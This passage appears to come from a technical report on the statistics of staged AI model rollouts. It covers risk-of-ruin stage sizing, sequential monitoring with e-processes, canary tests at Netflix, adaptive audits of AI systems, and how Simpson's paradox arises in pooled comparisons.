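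This default is dangerous for rare harms. At a 1% share, the assistant gets 700 candidate trials in seven days. If the baseline causes a severe failure once in 10,000 requests and the candidate causes one in 1,000, the candidate has about an even chance of completing all 700 trials without one. The rule would then expand the rollout because there were too few trials to reveal the higher failure rate.

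Most LinkedIn experiments have over 100 metrics. The rule expands the rollout if at least 80% of the metrics are tolerable and none shows an intolerable change after an adjustment for the number of tests. With 100 metrics, up to 20 can remain undecided. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee for this version.

In a replay of 484 past experiments, the rule would have expanded 58% of them after one day at 5%, and the full week's data reversed none of those decisions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the week's data include the first day's and undecided cases count as approvals on day seven. In the replay, the rule took a median of 12 days to reach 50%, about half the actual time, and stopped 29% of the experiments on the way. The replay can't show how many of the stopped experiments were harmful, or how many harmful ones the rule failed to stop.

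### Dividing the risk of ruin among stages

Neither company's rule limits the total risk of a rollout with many stages. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, designed a method that does, under certain assumptions. Let R_T be the total effect of the candidate on the users who received it, with losses counted as negative. The team chooses a budget B, such as −500, and a tolerance δ, such as 5%. The method then makes each stage as large as possible, up to half of the users, while keeping

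P(R_T ≤ B) ≤ δ.

The left side is the risk of ruin. R_T is the total when the rollout ends, so later gains can offset earlier losses.

To control this probability, the method gives each stage t its own tolerance, Δₜ. Before the stage begins, it limits the number of users so that, if the budget is still intact, the chance of overspending it by the end of the stage is at most Δₜ. It follows that

P(intact after stage t) ≥ (1 − Δₜ) × P(intact after stage t − 1).

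Applying this to every stage shows that the probability of finishing within the budget is at least (1 − Δ₁)(1 − Δ₂)…(1 − Δ_T). The team only has to choose tolerances that make this product at least 1 − δ. If δ is 5% and ten stages have equal tolerances, each tolerance is 1 − 0.95^(1/10), or 0.512%.

Li and colleagues present the product as less conservative than dividing δ by the number of stages. The gain is tiny here, since division gives 0.500%. The greater benefit is that a team can choose each tolerance just before the stage begins, or plan for an unlimited number of stages by making the tolerances shrink in proportion to 1/t². With δ at 5% and tolerances shrinking this way, the first stage gets about 3.1% and the second about 0.8%.

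A team can also divide the budget between stages, for example by limiting losses to 400 in the first five stages and 500 after that. This saves part of the budget for later stages, which helps when the developers expect the candidate to improve during the rollout.

### From a forecast to a stage size

The method calculates the chance of exceeding the budget from a forecast of the total effect after the next stage. Li and colleagues assume that each version has one unknown mean throughout the rollout, with a normal prior. They also assume that individual outcomes are independent and normally distributed around that mean.

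Suppose M users have received the candidate so far, their outcomes add up to S, and the next stage would add m users. Let a₁ and v₁ be the posterior mean and variance of the candidate's average, and a₀ and v₀ those of the baseline's. Let s₁² and s₀² be the variances of individual outcomes. The forecast for the total effect is then a normal distribution with

mean = S + ma₁ − (M + m)a₀

variance = m²v₁ + ms₁² + (M + m)²v₀ + (M + m)s₀².

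The baseline's terms contain M + m because nobody has seen how the baseline would have performed for any of the candidate's users, past or future. An error in an estimated average affects every user in the same direction, so its variance grows with the square of the number of users. Luck in individual users' outcomes partly cancels out, so its variance grows only in proportion to the number of users.

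The stage is small enough if

mean − z × √variance ≥ b,

where b is the budget for this stage and z is the number of standard deviations that leaves a probability of Δₜ in the lower tail. For Δₜ at 0.512%, z is 2.57. Squaring the condition gives a quadratic equation in m, so a computer can find the largest permitted stage at once, without simulating thousands of possible outcomes.

### The first stages worked out

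Li and colleagues' simulations have ten stages of 500 users each, with prior means of 0, prior variances of 100 and outcome variances of 10. The budget is −500 and the total tolerance is 5%.

Before the first stage, M and S are 0, so the mean of the forecast is 0 whatever the size of the stage. Its variance is

100m² + 10m + 100m² + 10m = 200m² + 20m.

The condition becomes 2.57 × √(200m² + 20m) ≤ 500, or 200m² + 20m ≤ 37,900. The left side of the second inequality is 34,060 with 13 users and 39,480 with 14, so the first stage can have at most 13 of the 500 users, or 2.6%.

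Almost all of this caution comes from the prior, under which a loss of 36 per user is just plausible, although individual outcomes have a standard deviation of only about 3. If the prior variances were 1 instead of 100, the first stage could have 132 users. The tolerance matters much less. Raising the first stage's share from 0.512% to 3.1%, as in the plan for unlimited stages, increases its size only from 13 to 18 users.

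The second stage can be far larger. If the 13 users' average equals the baseline's, the method permits 206 users. The limit rises to the maximum of 250 if their average is better by 1, and falls to about 140 if it is worse by 1. But an average over 13 users is unreliable. A candidate that is truly worse by 1 per user has about a 13% chance of looking at least as good as the baseline.

The method also doesn't withdraw the candidate when it measures a small loss. If the candidate loses exactly 1 per user on average at every stage, the first five stages have 13, 140, 138, 35 and 9 users. By the time the method stops adding many users, it has used about 340 of the 500. It holds back the other 160 mainly because of the unobserved baseline outcomes. The method should therefore run alongside a monitor that can end the rollout as soon as the harm is clear.

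For an AI system, the normal prior is a more serious weakness. Suppose the assistant's team has a budget of 100 lost successes, knows that the baseline succeeds on 99% of requests, and expects the candidate to match it, give or take 2 percentage points. With the same tolerances, the first stage could have about 1,900 requests. If the candidate failed every time, it would lose about 1,900 successes, 19 times the budget. The normal prior gives such a failure almost no probability, but software does sometimes fail completely. A team can guard against this by starting with about 100 candidate requests, because total failure would then stay within the budget.

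### The simulated risk of ruin

Li and colleagues simulated whole rollouts 5,000 times in each of five settings to see how often a rollout exceeded the budget. The conference version of the paper, *Balance Risk and Reward*, lists the results.

| Setting | Actual risk of ruin | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Normal outcomes | 1.22% | 5% |
| Each user's two possible outcomes correlated | 1.52% | 5% |
| Yes-or-no outcomes | 1.30% | 5% |
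| Outcomes with more extreme values | 1.24% | 5% |
| Normal outcomes, candidate's effect falling at each stage | 18.28% | 5% |

The paper describes the candidate as better by 1 per user in the first four settings, but its formulas for yes-or-no outcomes and for extreme values make the candidate worse by 1. All four simulations almost certainly used the worse candidate. A candidate with normally distributed outcomes that gained 1 per user would have only about an e^(−50) chance of ever losing 500.

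The method gave similar results for three very different types of outcome, which is good evidence that it doesn't depend on normally distributed outcomes when effects are steady and there are enough users. Sums of many independent outcomes are close to normal even if the outcomes themselves are not. This approximation would not help with a severe failure that occurs once in 10,000 requests, because most stages would contain no such failures.

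The correlated setting has a correlation of 0.8 between what a user would do with the candidate and what the same user would do with the baseline. This makes the method overestimate the remaining budget when the candidate happens to get easy users, because the baseline would have done well with them too. Different users remained independent, so the setting does not test whether the method can cope with failures that spread from one user to another.

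In another 500 simulated rollouts, the candidate began worse than the baseline by 2 per user and improved by 0.5 at each stage. With a small budget or a low tolerance, some rollouts never reached 50% because early losses had used up the budget needed for later stages. Rationing the budget made rollouts expand faster once the candidate had improved.

### Why a worsening candidate defeated the method

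In the setting with an 18.28% risk of ruin, the candidate matched the baseline at the first stage, lost 1 per user at the second, 2 at the third, and so on. The method forecasts the next stage from the average of all earlier ones, so its forecasts always lagged behind the growing losses. The table shows what happens if every measured average equals its true value.

| Stage | Candidate users | Forecast loss per user | True loss per user | Total loss so far |
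|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 206 | 0 | 1 | 206 |
| 3 | 101 | 0.94 | 2 | 408 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.27 | 3 | 408 |

The method's predicted loss for the third stage was about 95, but the actual loss was 202. The method stopped before the fourth stage, but little of the safety margin remained. With 320 candidate users, chance typically moves the total loss by about 80 in either direction, so a rollout with an expected loss of 408 has roughly a one-in-eight chance of losing more than 500. Much of the remaining risk probably comes from runs in which the early users happened to do well, which made the method expand even faster.

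All the outcomes in this setting were independent. Li and colleagues prove that the method can work for independent outcomes whose distribution changes, but only if the total is close to normally distributed, the prior is not too optimistic, and the variance estimates are not too low. The candidate's average effect at the next stage must also be at least as good as its average over the earlier stages, and the falling effect broke this condition.

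When results are independent, their average becomes more accurate as the number of users grows, but it may still be a poor forecast because the next stage may be different. Larger early stages can make this problem worse by reducing v₁, the method's uncertainty about the candidate's average, even though that average is out of date.

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* gives a reason to expect such problems when a team retrains a model because its data have changed. The change may have corrupted the new version's training data. The paper therefore treats the length of the comparison and the margin for rollback as settings to vary in experiments, not fixed rules of thumb.

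### A comparison with a LinkedIn rollout

Li and colleagues also applied the method to a six-stage rollout at LinkedIn. Privacy rules kept them from using individual results, so they simulated users from each stage's actual means and variances, with the population scaled down by a factor of 10,000. LinkedIn's staff had chosen the percentage for each stage without a stated budget. Their schedule roughly matched the one the method produced with a budget of −1,500, a 1% tolerance and a limit of −400 in the first four stages.

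Li and colleagues suggest that a team could use the method this way to work out what budget and tolerance an existing schedule implies. This is useful, but many combinations of prior, budget, tolerance and rationing could produce similar schedules. This one rollout was also a weak test of safety, because the candidate's mean was at least as high as the baseline's at every stage.

The method also combines the baseline's results from all stages into one average, which can distort the comparison when results change between stages. In the LinkedIn figures, the means of both versions fell from about 0.375 to 0.232 at the fourth stage, so the candidate did no worse relative to the baseline than before. Suppose the candidate's shares in the first four stages were 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%. Nearly half of its users would then come from the fourth stage, compared with about an eighth of the baseline's.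 The candidate's overall mean would be 0.307 and the baseline's 0.355, so the method would estimate a loss of about 385 when there was actually a gain of about 2.

This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison of combined groups contradicts the comparison within every group. The error is on the cautious side here, but if both means had risen, it would have made the candidate look better than it was. Zhao and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the control group the same size as the candidate group at each stage. A team that wants to use all the baseline's results can instead estimate the difference separately for each stage and add up the losses.

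### Thompson sampling as a ramp

Thompson sampling is a common bandit method that chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the data. For comparison, Li and colleagues used a version from clinical trials. If p is the probability that the candidate is better, its share is

pᶜ / (pᶜ + (1 − p)ᶜ),

where c is a setting that the team chooses. With c at 1, the share is simply p.

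In simulations of the improving candidate and the LinkedIn rollout, this rule started too aggressively when c was small and expanded too slowly when c was large. The prior was centered on the candidate being worse by 2, with little uncertainty, so p started at about 1 in 8 billion. Under the rule's formula, starting the candidate at a 1% share then requires a c of about 0.2. A c small enough to allow a reasonable start also weakens the response to bad results, because at 0.2 a candidate that is 99.9% likely to be worse still gets 20% of users.

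Li and colleagues conclude that their method significantly outperforms the main existing alternative. Their simulations show that Thompson sampling is poor at keeping within a budget, as expected, because its formula doesn't include one. Uber's risk-based ramp would have been a more demanding comparison, because it also limits the probability of exceeding a fixed loss.

### Harms that don't fit on one scale

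The method represents each user's outcome as a single number and adds these numbers up. As with the earlier limits, this is a problem for a developer who can't say how many poor answers are as bad as one severe failure.

An extension by Li and colleagues accepts several measures per user and any formula that combines them into a cost, such as the worst effect on any measure. The measures still need a common scale, because finding the worst effect requires deciding how to compare a slow answer with a false one. The extension is also much more cautious, because it replaces the normal curve with Cantelli's inequality, a bound that holds for any distribution with a finite variance. At a tolerance of 0.512%, this requires a margin of 13.9 standard deviations instead of 2.57, which would shrink the first stage in the worked example from 13 users to 2. Li and colleagues describe preliminary simulations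 as satisfactory but give no figures.

Setting a separate limit for each harm works better here too. The developer can give each harm its own budget, calculate the stage size each one allows, and use the smallest, as Zhao and colleagues recommend for their risk-based ramp when there are several metrics. This slows the rollout only slightly. Dividing the 5% tolerance among five harms, each with the same prior and budget as in the worked example, reduces the first stage from 13 users to 11.

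The developer still has to specify how much of each harm is acceptable. If no amount of some harm is acceptable, the budget is 0, and the method allows no users to receive the candidate as long as any doubt about it remains. This result is consistent, but the developer learns nothing from the calculation.

When the harm is rare and the budget is small, the method can also make the next stage too large. After the first stage, Li and colleagues let the team estimate the outcome variances from the data. If neither version has caused the harm yet, both estimates are 0. The method then predicts no loss, with no uncertainty, and allows half of all users into the next stage. To prevent this, a team would have to replace the estimates with cautious upper bounds, such as ones based on the rule of three.

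A developer who can't choose a budget can use the calculation in reverse. Before approving a stage, the developer can work out how many harms of each kind the stage might cause if the candidate were as bad as the evidence allows. For example, after 5,000 trials without a severe failure, the rate could still be 0.06%. A stage of 2,000 requests might cause about one severe failure on average, and a stage of 5,000 might cause three. The developer can decide whether to accept that number of failures without comparing it to anything else.

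## Stopping rules and tests chosen as results arrive

Several of the rollout rules above rely on a separate monitor that can end the rollout as soon as the candidate looks harmful. This monitor checks the results repeatedly, which ordinary statistical tests don't account for.

### How repeated looks cause false alarms

An ordinary test produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the candidate is as good as the baseline. A team that stops the rollout when the p-value falls below 5% has a 5% chance of a false alarm, provided it fixes the sample size in advance and runs the test only once.

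Each additional look at the results adds another chance of a false alarm. In the running example, stopping at 10 or more failures in a day gave a false alarm on about 3% of days. Over ten days, an equally good candidate has about a 27% chance of causing at least one. When a team tests the accumulated total instead, the risk grows more slowly because successive looks share most of their data. For normally distributed data and a two-sided 5% test, it still reaches about 14% after five evenly spaced looks and 25% after twenty. Without a time limit, it reaches 100%, because the test compares a running sum with a fixed multiple of its typical size, and a random sum eventually exceeds any such multiple.

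*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) simulated two groups with identical distributions and tested them after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per group. Two standard tests set to a 5% false-alarm rate gave 64 and 57 false alarms in 100 runs. Testing less often only partly reduces this problem. In *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026), an ordinary confidence interval checked after each batch of data wrongly showed an improvement in 16.38% of 10,000 runs, compared with the 2.5% expected from one planned check.

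Optional stopping means using a test's results to decide when to end it. A team that reviews results only once a day can use a group-sequential test, which divides the permitted error among a few reviews planned in advance. A monitor that checks after every trial needs a different measure of evidence.

### Multiplying the evidence

Suppose the team accepts a failure rate of 1% and wants an alarm if the rate is 3%. After each trial, the monitor divides the probability of the outcome at a 3% rate by its probability at a 1% rate:

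failure: 0.03 / 0.01 = 3

success: 0.97 / 0.99 ≈ 0.98

The evidence starts at 1, and the monitor multiplies it by the ratio for each new outcome. After F failures and S successes, the evidence is 3^F × (0.97/0.99)^S. The alarm sounds when the evidence reaches 20. The evidence is a sequential likelihood ratio, the basis of a test Abraham Wald published in 1945.

Two failures can raise the evidence to 9 at most. A third triggers the alarm if it comes within the first 17 trials, since 27 × 0.98¹⁴ is slightly above 20. The limit is 72 trials for a fourth failure and 127 for a fifth, so each further failure extends it by about 55 trials.

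A four-step proof shows that the threshold of 20 keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, however long the monitor runs.

1. If the true failure rate is 1%, the expected ratio for the next trial is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99) = 0.03 + 0.97 = 1.
2. The expected evidence after the next trial therefore equals the current evidence, as a gambler's expected wealth does in a fair game.
3. Let the monitor stop when the evidence reaches 20, or at trial N if that comes first. Leaving a fair game early doesn't change the expected wealth, so the expected evidence at the stop is still 1.
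4. If the evidence reaches 20 with probability a, its expected value is at least 20a, because it is never negative. So 20a is at most 1, and a is at most 5%.

The argument holds for every N, so it also holds for a test that never ends. For any error level α, the probability that the evidence ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Jean Ville published this result, known as Ville's inequality, in 1939. The actual chance of a false alarm here is about 3.5%, because the last failure usually raises the evidence well above 20.

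If the candidate fails 3% of the time, the alarm comes after about 260 trials on average, or half a day at a 5% share. At a 2% failure rate, it takes about 1,700 trials. Below about 1.8%, the evidence tends to shrink, and the alarm may never come. A team that worries about smaller defects can run several versions of the test with different alternative rates and average their evidence, since an average of fair games is also fair.

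The absence of an alarm from this monitor is therefore weak support for expanding a rollout. For that decision, the team can reverse the test and collect evidence against a failure rate of 3% or more. Each success then multiplies the evidence by 1.02, and each failure divides it by 3. A run of 147 successes reaches the threshold, and a candidate with a 1% failure rate reaches it in about 325 trials on average. With one planned look, 99 trials without a failure would be enough. The reversed test needs more because it lets the team look at the results at any time.

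### What the guarantee requires

The running product is an example of a test supermartingale. *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (Sandoval, Waudby-Smith and Jordan, 2026) defines this as a quantity that, whenever the hypothesis under test is true, is never negative, has an expected first value of at most 1 and, given the history so far, has an expected next value no higher than its current one. An e-process is any non-negative running measure that never exceeds a test supermartingale, which may be a different one for each probability distribution the hypothesis allows. Ville's inequality therefore applies to e-processes too.

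For the 1% monitor, let q be the probability that the next trial fails, given everything that has happened so far. The expected ratio is

3q + 0.98(1 − q) ≈ 0.98 + 2.02q,

which is at most 1 exactly when q is at most 1%. The guarantee needs this to hold before every trial. It doesn't need independence or a constant failure rate. The rate can depend on earlier outcomes and can rise and fall, as long as it never exceeds 1% given the history.

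A long-run average failure rate of 1% is not enough. If users who hit a failure always retry twice and fail both times, q jumps to 100% after the first failure, and each group of three failures multiplies the evidence by 27. The chance of a false alarm is then about 25%, even if the overall failure rate stays at 1%.

If the 1% rate in the ratio is wrong, the guarantee may not hold, whereas a poor guess for the alternative, 3%, only makes the monitor slower.

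Estimating the probabilities from data introduces a similar risk. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares monitors that check a language model's answer as it appears and flag it if it seems wrong or harmful. One monitor builds an e-process from densities learned from labelled examples. On mathematics problems answered by a small Mistral model, it exceeded its false-alarm limit when that limit was 5% or 10%, probably because the learned densities were inaccurate. A simpler monitor, which flags an answer when a safety score falls below a calibrated threshold, detected about as many failures overall and caught them earlier. An e-process is most useful when the team can state the hypothesis directly, for example as a maximum failure rate.

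### Comparing the candidate with the baseline

If requests become harder for both systems, the candidate can exceed a fixed limit of 1% even when it is no worse than the baseline. Comparing the candidate with the baseline's old record can mislead in the same way. Lindon and Malek (2022), in *Anytime-Valid Inference For Multinomial Count Data*, avoid this problem by looking only at which system each event comes from.

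Suppose the software sends each request to the candidate with probability 5%. If the failure rates are r₁ for the candidate and r₀ for the baseline, the probability that the next failure comes from the candidate is

0.05r₁ / (0.05r₁ + 0.95r₀).

When the candidate receives 5% of traffic and both systems fail at the same rate, the probability that a given failure came from the candidate is 5%. This holds whatever the common rate is, so a trend that affects both systems equally cancels out. If the candidate fails twice as often as the baseline, the probability is 9.5%. A monitor designed to detect this doubling multiplies the evidence against equal rates by 1.90 for each candidate failure and by 0.95 for each baseline failure. When the rollout expands, the monitor recalculates these factors using the candidate's new share of traffic.

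With failure rates of 1% and 2%, the two systems together produce about 105 failures a day. On average, the evidence reaches 20 after about 190 failures, or slightly less than two days. With an equal split, it reaches 20 after about 55 failures, or roughly nine hours, but the test causes about 18 extra failures instead of 9.

Lindon and Malek update the alternative as events arrive instead of fixing it in advance. In the simplest version of their test, the bet on each system is (its events so far + 1) / (total events so far + number of systems). If the candidate in a two-system test has caused 3 of the first 19 failures, the next bet on it is 4/21, or 19%. This version detects large differences quickly, but starting with bets closer to the assigned shares detects small differences sooner.

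The method relies on random assignment with known probabilities, and the same test can check whether the assignment follows them. In an example from Lindon and Malek, a fault sent 10%, 30% and 60% of users to three groups instead of the intended 10%, 40% and 50%. The test detected the fault after 144 users.

Netflix's software often records successes but not failures, so the company compares counts of successes. This would work poorly for the reliable assistant in the running example, because doubling the candidate's failure rate from 1% to 2% would lower its share of all successes only from 5% to 4.95%.

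### Canary tests at Netflix

Netflix used to run canary tests with statistics designed for checking results only once, but its developers repeated the tests to try to catch defects early. Lindon and colleagues replaced them with tests that stay valid under continuous monitoring. The new tests compare whole distributions, because an average can miss a serious defect. For example, a release might not change the average delay before a video starts but make the longest delays much longer, which affects users who already have slow connections.

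The method draws a band around each version's distribution, wide enough that the bands have a chosen probability of containing the true distributions throughout the test. It raises an alarm when the bands separate in the harmful direction. If the versions are equally good, this may never happen, so a second rule ends the test once the data show that any difference is smaller than a tolerance the developer chose.

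Under the paper's formulas, a 95% band after 5,000 observations is about twice as wide as a band for a single look at the data, so the same precision takes about four times as many observations. In return, the new test strictly limits false alarms. It had none in the 100 simulated runs where the standard tests failed.

In one real canary, the monitor detected an increase in the starting delay after about 65 seconds. By 100 seconds, the estimated increase in the median delay was between 11 and 255 milliseconds. In another canary, a bug kept videos from playing on several types of device, and the monitor detected the drop in successful starts in about 11 seconds. The earlier tests would have taken 30 minutes or more. Lindon and Malek report that their method took less than a second to catch a defect that would have affected about 60% of devices.

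These cases show how quickly a monitor can react to a clear defect when data arrive very fast, but they do not show how many defects it missed. With 500 candidate trials a day, the assistant's monitor could react this quickly only to the most severe failures. To save time, *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) uses regression to remove predictable differences between devices, which clearly shortened a canary test of video streaming.

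A canary usually tracks far more than one metric, and Lindon (2026) writes that a single test may monitor hundreds. With 200 metrics and a separate 5% chance of a false alarm for each, a harmless release could cause up to ten false alarms on average. Dividing the 5% equally among the metrics raises the threshold for each from 20 to 4,000. For the 1% monitor, the average time to detect a 3% failure rate would then rise from about 260 trials to 660. The threshold is 200 times as high but takes only about two and a half times as long to reach, because evidence that multiplies grows exponentially.

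Lindon recommends a method called e-BH, which limits the expected fraction of flagged metrics that are false alarms. Flagging a single metric out of 200 still requires evidence of 4,000, but e-BH can flag ten metrics together if each reaches 400. This makes it useful for detecting a defect that affects many metrics. e-BH works however the metrics depend on one another, whereas the original method, which uses p-values, needs a particular kind of positive dependence.

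Lindon also describes AI agents that investigate a failed canary. The agent reads the changed code, guesses at the cause, edits the program and launches another canary, and it can repeat this many times. If it runs 20 independent tests of harmless changes, each with a 5% false alarm rate, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, and it may base its next edits on that result. Lindon proposes procedures that control the rate of false discoveries over an unlimited series of tests. This is a sound precaution, but he overstates when he calls formal guarantees the only available protection, because repeating a surprising test on fresh data also helps.

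### Choosing test cases as an audit proceeds

Evaluators of AI systems often pick test cases one at a time, following up on weaknesses that earlier cases revealed. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) ask what such an audit can prove when it may involve only 10 to 50 cases and the evaluators haven't planned in advance how to choose cases or when to stop.

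The paper defines a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a fraction ε of all use and on which the system's average score is below a threshold q. The audit then tests two opposing hypotheses.

- The model's hypothesis is that no failure mode exists, so every group of that size scores at least q on average.
- The auditor's hypothesis is that the auditor's strategy will have found a failure mode by case m and will keep sampling from failure modes after that.

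Rejecting the model's hypothesis means that the system has a failure mode, while rejecting the auditor's hypothesis means only that the system has passed this particular audit.

To test the model's hypothesis, the auditor chooses a group, draws a case from it at random and updates a likelihood ratio. With q at 85% and a bet that the group's true score is 60%, a wrong answer multiplies the ratio by 0.40/0.15, or 2.67, and a correct one by 0.60/0.85, or 0.71. If the model's hypothesis is true, every group the auditor can choose has an error rate of at most 15%, so the expected multiplier never exceeds 1. The auditor can therefore use all earlier results to choose the next group and can stop at any time. If the bet is right, the ratio reaches 20 after fewer than 20 cases on average. The test needs so few cases because the gap is 25 percentage points, whereas the monitor for a 1% failure rate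 had to detect a gap of only two.

Zhou and colleagues prove that the auditor's hypothesis is harder to test. Before case m, no valid test can reject it with probability above the test's permitted error, because two audits can have identical records up to that point and only one may then find a failure mode. After case m, evidence can accumulate that the chosen groups score at least q. With a bet on 95%, the system would pass after 27 correct answers in a row.

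A pass shows that the system is robust only if the auditor is certain to eventually find a failure mode if one exists. Zhou and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the two hypotheses become exact opposites as m grows without limit. No real audit with 40 cases meets this standard, so the result is a reason to invest in good auditors and to interpret passes cautiously.

The first experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions with simulated right and wrong answers. In the faulty versions, accuracy on chemistry fell below the 85% threshold, to between 25% and 40% in the most severe case. An adaptive auditor retrained a small neural network after each answer to predict where the system would fail. Over 100 runs per setting, with at most 250 cases in each run, it found the fault much more often than strategies fixed in advance, which often passed faulty systems. An auditor told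 where the fault lay needed as few as 15 to 25 cases. No method reported a failure mode in the system without one.

The most powerful version of the test adjusted its bet to the failure rate seen so far and split its initial stake among many processes with different starting points. The split corrects a weakness of the simple likelihood ratio. After 1,000 trials at a 1% failure rate, the evidence in the earlier monitor has typically fallen to about 1/10,000. If the rate then rises to 3%, the monitor takes roughly 950 trials to raise an alarm, instead of the 260 it would take from a fresh start. A process that starts later avoids this decline, though it gets only part of the stake.

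The second experiment audited a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Human annotators had checked each of 81 notes for 28 categories, giving 2,268 items. The model agreed with them on 88% of items, but agreement by category ranged from 58% to 100%, and 11 categories were below the 83% threshold. The adaptive auditor was not given the categories, but it learned to sample mostly from the weak ones.

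Because the audit succeeded at finding weak cases, the audited cases aren't a reliable guide to average performance. If 80% of them came from categories with 65% agreement and the rest matched the system's true average of 88%, the observed average would be about 70%. An auditor who found more of the weak cases would report an even lower figure for the same system.

A pass also doesn't rule out low success rates in groups smaller than ε. The candidate described earlier succeeded on 60% of medical questions, which made up 1% of requests, and on 99.5% of the rest. With ε at 5%, any eligible group that includes all the medical questions must also contain at least four times as many other requests. The group's success rate is then at least 91.6%, so this candidate has no failure mode at a threshold of 85%.

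### One overall result or many local ones

An audit that samples groups unevenly can still estimate the average result in real use if it records the probability of choosing each group. Hait multiplies each result by the group's share of real use and divides it by the probability that the audit chose that group. If medical questions make up 1% of use but 20% of the test, each of their results gets a weight of 0.05. The expected value of the weighted results equals the average in real use, and a sequential method can monitor them together. The evaluator must choose the group before seeing the outcome. When a person picks cases by instinct, the probabilities are unknown and this correction is impossible.

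A team must also decide whether it needs only the overall result or a separate guarantee for each group. Hait measured how this choice affects the number of questions needed, using stored results from 15 language models on 57 subjects. The comparison used the two best models, which averaged 79.7% and 69.9%, and gave both the same sampled questions. A pooled test, which tracked only the overall difference, identified the better model after a median of 305 questions. When the method also had to maintain a valid interval for every subject, the best sampling rules needed a median of 23,985 to 30,385 questions, depending on how much weight each subject had.

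The second method divides both the questions and the permitted error among 57 subjects. Hait shows that, in a simplified case with equal groups, the number of trials grows at least in proportion to the number of groups. However, the comparison exaggerates the advantage of pooling when the team wants only an overall result. Hait deliberately used a conservative method for the local guarantees and points to sharper ways of combining evidence across groups.

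Between these extremes, a team can plan for several possible mixes of use. Establishing that the better model was ahead under each of three mixes took a median of 285 questions, compared with about 200 for a one-sided test of a single mix. This modest increase protects the team against a wrong guess about future users.

However, the leading model's advantage ranged from 0.3 to 31.6 percentage points across subjects, and a pooled result does not show this variation. For a rollout, a reasonable compromise is to pool ordinary requests and keep separate tests for a few groups where failures would do the most harm, such as medical questions.

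### Testing several candidates at once

Sandoval and colleagues study a test that can draw each trial from any of several sources. Suppose a team has four candidates and tests the hypothesis that none of them fails more than 1% of the time. Under this hypothesis, a trial of any candidate has an expected ratio of at most 1. The team can therefore use past results to choose which candidate to try next and multiply the ratios from all the trials, and the limit on false alarms still holds. If the product reaches the threshold, the team can conclude that at least one candidate fails more than 1% of the time, but not which one.

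The SPRUCE algorithm looks for the candidate that supplies evidence fastest. It works much like UCB but also has to learn the best bet for each candidate. Over a long test, its evidence grows at the same rate as if it had used the best candidate and the best bet from the start. This result assumes each candidate's outcomes are independent over time and come from a fixed distribution.

In a search for harm, the candidate that fails most usually supplies evidence fastest, so SPRUCE would send it most of the trials. That is desirable in an offline test but dangerous with live users. A team could cap each candidate's share of the trials or add the credit check from Conservative UCB. Both depend only on past results, so the limit on false alarms would still hold, but evidence would accumulate more slowly.

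## When success rates change during the rollout

Most of the rules described so far use earlier trials as evidence about later ones, which works only while success rates stay the same. In real use, rates change for several reasons, and the right fix depends on what has changed.

### What can change

A shared trend changes the success rates of both systems, as when requests get harder at weekends or a grader becomes stricter. Such a trend undermines both comparisons with the baseline's old record and monitors that use a fixed failure limit. A safety budget that measures losses against a fixed baseline rate, as Si and colleagues' does, will also attribute losses caused by harder requests to the candidate.

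The candidate's advantage can also change, for instance if it does better than the baseline by day and worse at night. Even a fair comparison of past results is then a poor forecast of the next stage. Rules that limit future losses by extrapolating from past results therefore fail, including Conservative UCB and the method of Li and colleagues. In simulations where the candidate steadily worsened, the risk of ruin under the latter method rose far above its tolerance.

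Finally, one of the systems can change. For example, an engineer might edit the candidate's instructions, a server fault might corrupt its answers, or an agent might rewrite its own memory. The earlier trials then come from a version that is no longer in use. If the baseline changes, falling back on it may no longer protect users.

Whether two systems share a trend depends on whether their failure rates are compared by ratio or by difference. Suppose the baseline fails on 1% of requests and the candidate on 2%, and then harder requests double both rates. The ratio is still two, so Lindon and Malek's test, which uses each system's share of the failures, is unaffected. But the difference has grown from one percentage point to two, so a forecast of lost successes based on the old difference will be half the true figure.

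### A better candidate that looks worse

Suppose a rollout has two stages of 10,000 requests each. The candidate handles 10% of the requests in the first stage and 50% in the second, when the requests happen to be much harder.

| | Candidate | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 7,920 of 9,000 (88%) |
| Stage 2 | 3,500 of 5,000 (70%) | 3,400 of 5,000 (68%) |
| Both stages pooled | 4,400 of 6,000 (73.3%) | 11,320 of 14,000 (80.9%) |

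The candidate is two points better in each stage and 7.5 points worse in the pooled figures. This is Simpson's paradox, as in the LinkedIn rollout. Let c and b be the fractions of the candidate's and the baseline's trials that came from stage 1, and let h be the drop in both success rates between the stages. When the true advantage, d, is the same in both stages,

pooled difference = d + (c − b)h.

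Here c is 1/6, b is 9/14 and h is 20 points, so the second term, which comes entirely from the timing of the trials, is −9.5 points.

The second term is zero if c equals b, which happens when the candidate's share stays constant. Qin and Russo (2022), in *Adaptive Experimentation in the Presence of Exogenous Nonstationary Variation*, point out that this is why ordinary randomised trials, unlike bandit algorithms, are robust to changes over time. A bandit changes the shares in response to results, so the shares can become correlated with anything else that changed in the same period. In a staged rollout the candidate's share normally only goes up, so a disproportionate number of its trials come late.

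An automatic rule that relies on pooled averages can also be slow to correct a mistake. If the rule now sends every request to the system with the higher average, the baseline will handle the next 19,750 requests before its average falls to the candidate's outdated 73.3%. Over those requests, the mistake results in about 395 fewer successes.

Pooling gave the wrong answer in the example even though both stages had a concurrent control. As in the LinkedIn case, taking the difference within each stage fixes this. Averaging the two differences, with more weight on the more precise one, gives an advantage of 2 points with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The pooled difference has almost the same standard deviation, so an analyst who relied on it would reject the better system with great confidence.

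Bofill Roig and colleagues describe the same remedy for clinical trials, where a new period begins whenever the allocation changes. Success rates may drift within a period without causing bias, because random assignment gives both systems the same mix of easy and hard hours. A rule that changes the allocation after every request leaves no such periods to compare, so it needs a different remedy.

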